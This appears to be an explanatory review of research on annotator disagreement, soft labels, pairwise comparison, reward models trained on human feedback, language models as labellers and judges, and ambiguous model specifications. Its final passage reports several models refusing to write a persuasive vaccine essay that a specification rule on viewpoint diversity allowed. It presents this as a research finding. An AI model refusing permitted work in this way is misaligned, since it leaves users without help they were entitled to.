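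*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also treated more comments as contested than the annotators had, and were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones.

### Predicting each worker's answer

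A distribution of labels does not show which workers disagreed. If the same three people dissent on every joke about religion, a requester may want to know that, and can train a model to predict each worker's answer separately.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results of a competition on learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams took part, using four collections of text that covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, the individual answers, or both. The three highest-ranked systems for distributions all predicted individual answers first and then combined them.

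Predicting individual annotators' answers worked much better on some datasets than others. For irony, which had 506 annotators, the best system mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers. Always predicting the most common answer had an error rate of 31.6%, and only the winning team did significantly better. For the task about sentences, which had four annotators, the best system's error rate was 12.4%, against 34.5% for the most common answer.

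Each of the four annotators had labelled hundreds of items, so there was more data to learn from. They had also written explanations of their labels, which the leading systems used. Explanations may reveal much of the answer, and few data sets include them.

The winning team found that details such as an annotator's age, gender or nationality added almost nothing to its model's predictions once the model was given examples of that person's earlier labels. Another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether any system can predict a new annotator's labels.

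### Comparing items instead of sorting them

Workers with different thresholds for "toxic" may disagree about whether a comment is toxic but agree that it is worse than another one. Asking them to compare comments avoids those thresholds. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues propose asking workers which of two items has more of a quality and combining the answers with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players (*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, 2023).

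Every item starts with the same rating. Before a comparison, the expected score for item A against item B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Afterwards, A's rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is 1 if the worker chose A, 0 if the worker chose B and 0.5 for a tie, and k sets the size of the adjustment. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 32, an item that beats an equally rated one gains 16 points, but one that beats an item rated 400 points lower gains only about 3.

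Narimanzadeh and colleagues report that comparisons are more accurate than majority voting and amplify workers' biases less. Both claims rest on simulations in which 100 artificial workers labelled 512 artificial items. The accuracy advantage was clearest when workers' thresholds varied widely. When workers perceived the items differently, or some answered at random, the two methods were about equally accurate for the same number of tasks, and comparisons became more accurate only as the researchers added more of them.

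In 1,640 tasks, Mechanical Turk workers compared 41 Twitter conversations about climate change and judged which showed more disagreement. The researchers then checked how closely smaller samples of these comparisons reproduced the ratings from the full set. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Ten thousand items would therefore need about 13 times as many comparisons as one thousand, whereas comparing every possible pair would take about 100 times as many. Nobody labelled the conversations by majority vote, so this part of the study does not show whether comparisons or majority votes work better.

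*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that human annotators were faster and more consistent when they compared image captions than when they rated them one at a time. Comparing can still take much more time in total, because there are so many pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts spent about 7 hours in total rating paintings individually and 108 hours comparing them in pairs.

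Comparisons rank items but do not establish where a category ends. Workers might all agree that a Labrador is more dog-like than a statue, and a statue more dog-like than an aeroplane, without settling whether statues count. The simulation avoided this problem by defining the correct boundary as the average item. In a real collection of comments, that rule could label roughly half "toxic" even if nearly all were polite. Comparisons suit a requester who wants a ranking, but one who needs yes-or-no labels still has to choose the cut-off.

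### When the votes record confusion

All these methods assume that the disagreement is worth keeping, which may not be true for the toy dogs. If six of nine workers count toys as dogs, the soft label is 0.67, but the car company wants 0 and the toy shop wants 1. The workers disagreed because they were guessing what an unclear question meant, not because they had conflicting values.

A soft label reduces the loss. For the car company, a model that gives a toy a 67% chance of being a dog has a loss of 1.10, compared with 3.00 for one that gives it a 95% chance. But a clarifying sentence in the instructions would have removed the error.

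In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much disagreement is error by asking annotators to reconsider their own reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. The researchers classed a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

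In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator, apparently misreading cents as dollars, thought the second sentence followed from the first, and another thought it was a contradiction. The other two chose "neither", because the maximum price can't be inferred from the minimum. In the second round, the first two annotators rejected their own explanations. A soft label from the original answers would have taught a model that the sentences had three reasonable readings.

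Across the data set, the annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels turned out to be errors. Agreement, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed these rejected explanations, and to 0.69 when they kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second filter was almost bound to raise agreement.

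The study also supports the view that some disagreement is legitimate, because much of the variation remained after review. Items had an average of 1.76 distinct labels at first, 1.50 after annotators checked their own labels and 1.28 after they checked one another's. The items were unusually contentious, since they were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Some annotators may also have changed their minds after reading a colleague's argument, in which case their first answer was a defensible reading rather than a mistake.

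In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to develop a statistical test of whether to keep disagreement. They estimated how much the second-round judgements depended on the item, the judge, and the pairing of judge and author. They recommend clearer items and instructions if most variation comes from the items, and preserving the disagreement if most comes from stable differences between people. Judges varied most, with a standard deviation of 1.08 on the log-odds scale, followed by items at 0.97 and pairings at 0.48. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had stable individual readings.

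That conclusion does not show that the readings should be kept. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own work, so part of the pairing effect could be a tendency to agree with oneself. More importantly, workers who split into camps over how to label statues would also produce stable differences, so the test would support keeping a disagreement that one sentence in the instructions could end. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits or training can produce the same pattern, and describe their test as evidence of legitimate variation, not proof.

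### Agreement produced by suggestions

Disagreement can also shrink without anyone clarifying the question or resolving a difference of opinion. *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 18 volunteers were asked to divide videos into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. An abnormal event was anything criminal, accidental or catastrophic. Six volunteers worked on each of the 30 videos, and three of the six first saw segments suggested by an AI system.

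The suggestions reduced the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.67 among volunteers who saw suggestions and 0.62 among those who did not. Both groups matched the consensus about equally well, at 0.64 and 0.63. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions reduced random variation without distorting people's judgement.

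The comparison with the consensus is weak evidence for this, because the consensus came from all six people, including the three who had seen the suggestions. If the AI system had drawn those three towards its boundaries, it would have moved the consensus in the same direction. The volunteers may have agreed more only because they started from the same segments. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that suggestions can anchor annotators. A stronger test would compare both groups with a consensus from separate annotators who had seen no suggestions, or include some deliberately wrong suggestions to see how many people accept them.

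A requester who uses AI suggestions on a descriptive project therefore risks collecting the system's opinion repeatedly. On a prescriptive project, the suggestions are less of a concern if the system follows the requester's rule, but the requester still needs gold labels to check that it does.

### Deciding whether to write a rule

Whether to use one clear rule depends first on who has the authority to set the boundary. A car company can decide whether statues count as dogs, because the labels are for its own model. A platform can set its own content policy, though the people whose posts it removes have good reason to want a say. A team measuring what people find offensive does not have the authority to decide that for them.

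The right remedy also depends on whether informed workers would still disagree after the requester clarifies the task and asks again. In a descriptive project, this clarification should explain the question without supplying the answer. Workers asked "Is this comment offensive?" may not know whether to report their own reaction or predict other people's, so Röttger and colleagues told their descriptive group to disregard what others might think. Workers who are unsure of their own answers may also need more context. When Chen and Zhang supplied it, uncertainty on the most ambiguous tenth of items fell by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxic comments.

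Together, the two questions give four cases:

| | Workers agree after clarification | Workers still differ |
|---|---|---|
| **The requester may set the boundary** | Use one label, after checking a sample against the requester's intent | Look for errors and gaps in the rule, then have the requester decide the remaining items |
| **The boundary is not the requester's to set** | Use one label and discard the votes from the unclear version | Keep the distribution or the individual answers, and record who the workers were |

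Suppose nine workers split six to three over whether a comment is offensive, and the requester then clarifies that the question is about their own reactions. If all nine then agree, the original soft label of 0.67 reflected confusion about the question, and the requester should drop it. If the split remains, and the workers give the same answers when they see the comment again, it is much better evidence that their views really differ.

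A platform may need both kinds of label. It could use prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its policy, and a descriptive survey to find out how many users would object to the model's decisions. It should collect the two separately, asking labellers directly whether a comment breaks the policy and asking survey respondents what they think of it.

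## What ambiguous labels do to trained models and machine labellers

Requesters usually collect labels to train a model, and errors from a shared misreading damage the model far more than the same number of random errors. Suppose a car company buys one label per image, and careless workers flip 20% of the labels at random. About 80% of the toy dogs are still labelled "no dog", as the company wants, and about 80% of the Labradors are still labelled "dog". A model that learns the most common label for each kind of image will still label both kinds correctly.

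Now suppose the workers make no slips, but 60% of them count toys as dogs because the instructions don't mention toys. The most common label for a toy is then "dog", and the model learns that toys are dogs. More data of the same kind helps in the first case but confirms the mistake in the second. The chance that most of the labels on toys are right is as follows:

| Toy dogs in the training data | 20% of labels flipped at random | 60% of workers count toys as dogs |
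|---|---|---|
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A requester who buys only one label per image still has the same problem as with majority voting, because training in effect takes a majority vote across the labels of many similar images.

The share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of how many mistakes the trained model will make. If toys make up 5% of the images, the misreading corrupts only 3% of all labels, compared with 20% for the random flips. Yet the model trained on the misread labels gets every toy wrong, while the model trained on the randomly flipped labels can get every image right.

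### Relabelling or labelling new items

Random slips still do harm when data is scarce, because a flexible model can memorise individual wrong labels. A requester can buy several labels per item to remove the slips, or spend the same money on labelling new items. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) compares the two options. With a budget of 500 labels and workers who are right 75% of the time, a requester could label 500 items once each, or ask two workers about each item and a third if they disagree. The second option takes 2.375 labels per item on average, so the budget covers about 210 items, with 84% of the final labels right.

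Relabelling helped most when the budget was small, the workers were moderately accurate and the model could fit complicated patterns. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify people as senior citizens by age. If the model can only choose one cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move the cut-off, and labelling new items helps more than relabelling old ones. A model that can classify each age separately will reproduce the wrong labels, so it needs more accurate ones.

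With enough data, even flexible models learn not to fit random noise. In simulations with decision trees, which are flexible models, labelling new items began to work better than relabelling existing ones at a budget of about 60,000 labels when workers were right 75% of the time, and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time.

These results assume that workers err independently and are right more than half the time. When most workers share a misreading, neither option helps, and the company would do better to spend the money finding out which kinds of image are borderline.

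### Test sets that contain the same mistake

A test set is a set of labelled items that a requester keeps out of training and uses to measure the finished model. Lin and colleagues say that high accuracy is paramount for test labels. Extra votes make the test more misleading if the workers follow the same unclear instructions, even though the need for accuracy seems a good reason to buy them.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 50 of them toy dogs, and two models label the other 950 correctly. One model calls every toy "dog" and the other calls every toy "no dog", as the company wants. If the test labels on the other 950 images are correct, the models score as follows:

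| Source of the test labels | Model that calls toys "dog" | Model that calls toys "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The requester | 95.0% | 100% |
| One worker per image | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Majority of nine workers | 98.7% | 96.3% |

If the company relied on the workers' labels, it would choose the wrong model, and the nine-worker test would make that choice look safer. The company could discover the mistake by labelling some of the toys itself.

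### Training on human feedback

Chatbot developers use a similar process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says this process assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. It argues that some answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on context, and some reflect no preference.

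Unclear instructions matter here too, because "Which answer is better?" doesn't tell people whether to favour a short answer or a thorough one. A common type of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a reward, r, and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the longer one gets a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The next stage of training can greatly magnify this difference. Developers commonly penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a chatbot that started at even odds would give the longer answer about 98% of the time, although 40% of people preferred the shorter one.

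Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why people disagree in two existing collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, and found that people favoured different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes, which could overlap. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

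Another 20% and 22% involved requests with more than one valid interpretation. For example, a user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer described the software and the other behaved like it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error. Some of it may come from missing instructions. A company could tell labellers to prefer the shorter of two complete answers, and those without strong views about length would probably follow the rule. The researchers analysed comparisons that others had already collected, so they could not test this by clarifying the task and asking again. Refusals were another source of disagreement, and the researchers point to work by Mu and others (2024) on rules for when each type of refusal is appropriate.

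In principle, a reward model could represent an even split by giving both answers the same reward. In practice, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. Even for pairs that most people called a tie, one published reward model gave its favoured answer an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% for pairs on which people agreed. (The chance for the favoured answer cannot fall below 50%.)

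Training on every person's choice instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. A new design that predicts a range of rewards was better than standard reward models at identifying disputed pairs, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. Writing down the relevant preference for each pair beforehand helped avoid this, and also improved the labels that language models gave. This came from initial experiments, but it makes sense because, once the preference is written down, two people who want different things no longer appear to be giving contradictory answers to the same question.

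*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) builds estimates of each annotator's consistency into training and reports better results with models of up to 8 billion parameters. This should help with careless annotators, but not with a shared misreading, which people can apply consistently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when annotators validly disagree, the method of combining their answers determines which interpretations the model learns about.

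### Language models as labellers

Many requesters now give their instructions to a language model instead of crowd workers. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn that models "do not magically resolve conceptual ambiguity" and need clear instructions just as people do.

Fang and colleagues' main example is rating how specific a student's study goal is, with a sample answer for each score. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Naming the tutorial and promising to read all the materials scores 1. Adding that the materials are five assigned articles scores 2. Agreement among four expert annotators was above 0.85 on this task, so the researchers expect a model to do about as well. They advise against expecting a near-perfect match from a model when experts agree only moderately.

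In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) measured how much guidelines help LLMs label text. The models marked the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts from three data sets. The models received either a short prompt, the guidelines that human annotators had used, or a refined version of those guidelines.

To refine the guidelines, a model labelled ten documents that already had gold labels. The system found the most common type of mistake, and the model explained it and wrote a rule with exceptions. The system added the rule to the guidelines and repeated the process until the score stopped improving. The researchers then tested the result on 100 other documents. The F1 scores for two of the data sets, counting only exact matches, were:

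| Data set | Model | Short prompt | Original guidelines | Refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On the third data set, BioRED, the original guidelines raised GPT-5's score from 0.74 to 0.76 and Gemini's from 0.61 to 0.67. Most of the improvement on all three data sets therefore came from decisions that people had already written down. Kim and colleagues believe the models lacked information about each data set's conventions, such as exactly which words to mark, rather than medical knowledge.

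Refinement typically added only 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on every data set for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. Ten documents may also be too few to include every kind of mistake.

The new rules also had side effects. In one run, GPT-5 had missed seven mentions of general disease classes in the ten documents. The first new rule required it to mark conditions in lists, including those after phrases such as "characterized by". This rule reduced the missed mentions to one and fixed five errors of another kind. But refinement caused a false positive in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation", probably because the rule was too broad.

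People's labels can change just as much when a requester refines broad guidelines. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the language-learning company Duolingo to label short texts by who might plausibly say them, such as a child, a parent or a vegetarian. The original guidelines left a lot to personal judgement. The team used a language model to find recurring patterns in the labels, and language experts turned these patterns into more detailed rules. Under the new rules, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counts as something a vegetarian would say, because it is a neutral description.

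Annotators then relabelled part of the data. For the speaker's gender, kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese, where the old labels barely predicted the new ones. The team had chosen many of the texts because a model's labels differed from the old ones, so the change across the whole collection was probably smaller.

The detailed rules mostly helped models reproduce the new labels. Four models scored higher with the rules in 27 of 35 comparisons. GPT-4.1's F1 for meat-eaters, for example, rose from 51.7% to 85.7%. But for texts on "serious" themes, the rules lowered the scores of all three models that Gao and colleagues could compare. The researchers suggest that this label is more subjective than most of the others.

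### Comparing models with several annotators

With only one gold label per item, a requester cannot tell whether a model's mismatch is an error or an answer that some careful people would also give. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore had five professional annotators label each of 10,500 items, divided equally among seven tasks. Before the main work on each task, all ten annotators in the pool labelled about 50 items and asked questions about the guidelines. The researchers answered the questions and revised the guidelines.

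Even after this clarification, agreement varied widely. Fleiss's kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories, 0.45 for sorting social texts into 15, and 0.39 for a yes-or-no question about medical privacy. Ke and colleagues say the clarification ensures that the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty, not different readings of the rules. That seems too optimistic, because a kind of item that makes up 1% of the data has about a 60% chance of not appearing among 50 items, in which case nobody could have asked about it.

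The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least two of the five annotators had given it. On average, people scored 88.9% and a model with a basic prompt scored 59.9%. A system of four cooperating models, which learned rules from its mistakes on 200 labelled items per task, scored 74.7%. The measure is lenient on the yes-or-no task because both answers count as correct if the annotators split three to two.

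Ke and colleagues also report that the system came within two points of human consistency. They calculated this by adding the system to the five people as a sixth annotator and measuring agreement among all six. But 10 of the 15 pairs consist of two people, so even a poor sixth annotator would lower the score only moderately. The 14-point gap in accuracy better shows how far the system fell short.

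### Voting among models

A majority vote among several models can fail in the same way as a vote among people who share a misreading. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

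The majority vote beat the models' average accuracy of 74.6% and did better than 11 of the 15 models, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. If 15 models of average accuracy had made independent mistakes on equally hard questions, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was impossible to tell which one from the votes.

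These are mostly errors of knowledge, so they illustrate shared error rather than ambiguity. A few of the hardest questions were faulty. Two depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one included the answer "thirty percent (10%)".

### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

Developers also use language models as "judges" to rate other models' answers, and usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that this check has a problem when more than one rating is reasonable, because if raters may choose only one, their choice depends partly on how they break ties.

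An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), expresses this as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the share of raters who consider each set of answers reasonable, E represents careless errors, F represents how raters choose when several answers seem reasonable, and O is the resulting share of votes for each option.

Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic, and nobody makes careless errors. These invented figures compare people with two judges, each of which answers the question many times:

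| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choice of "yes" when both are | Final share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | does not arise | 40% |

Judge A's assessment of the comment is identical to people's, but it breaks ties differently, so its majority vote is the opposite of theirs. Judge B never rates both answers as reasonable, yet its final votes match people's exactly. A developer who looked only at the final votes would choose Judge B.

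Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected with the usual check performed up to 31% worse than those selected with this method.

The method would also help a requester find toy dogs, provided that some workers realise that both labels are defensible.

### Unclear rules for how models should behave

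AI companies write documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Language models often grade answers against these documents during training, so the documents serve as labelling instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how clear OpenAI's specification was. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from 12 models.

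Three models were then given the full specification and used to grade answers by five OpenAI models. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa for all three was 0.42. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights.

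In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. The specification required factual accuracy but left unclear whether an omission could violate it, an unstated boundary like the one around toy dogs. Newer graders may read more carefully, but that would not reveal which interpretation OpenAI intended.

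The failure rate depended heavily on the rule for combining the graders' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five answers failed on 9.7% of requests if a majority of graders had to object, but on 49.4% if one objection was enough.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault, because a clear and consistent one should usually allow at least one of them. All five answers failed for 5.1% of a sample of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of a random sample. The difference supports their argument, though some of these requests may have been hard for all five models.

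Disagreement between models did not reveal every problem. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The refusals fitted the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy but broke its rule about presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Since the models agreed, the researchers found this conflict only by also grading the answers against the written rules.
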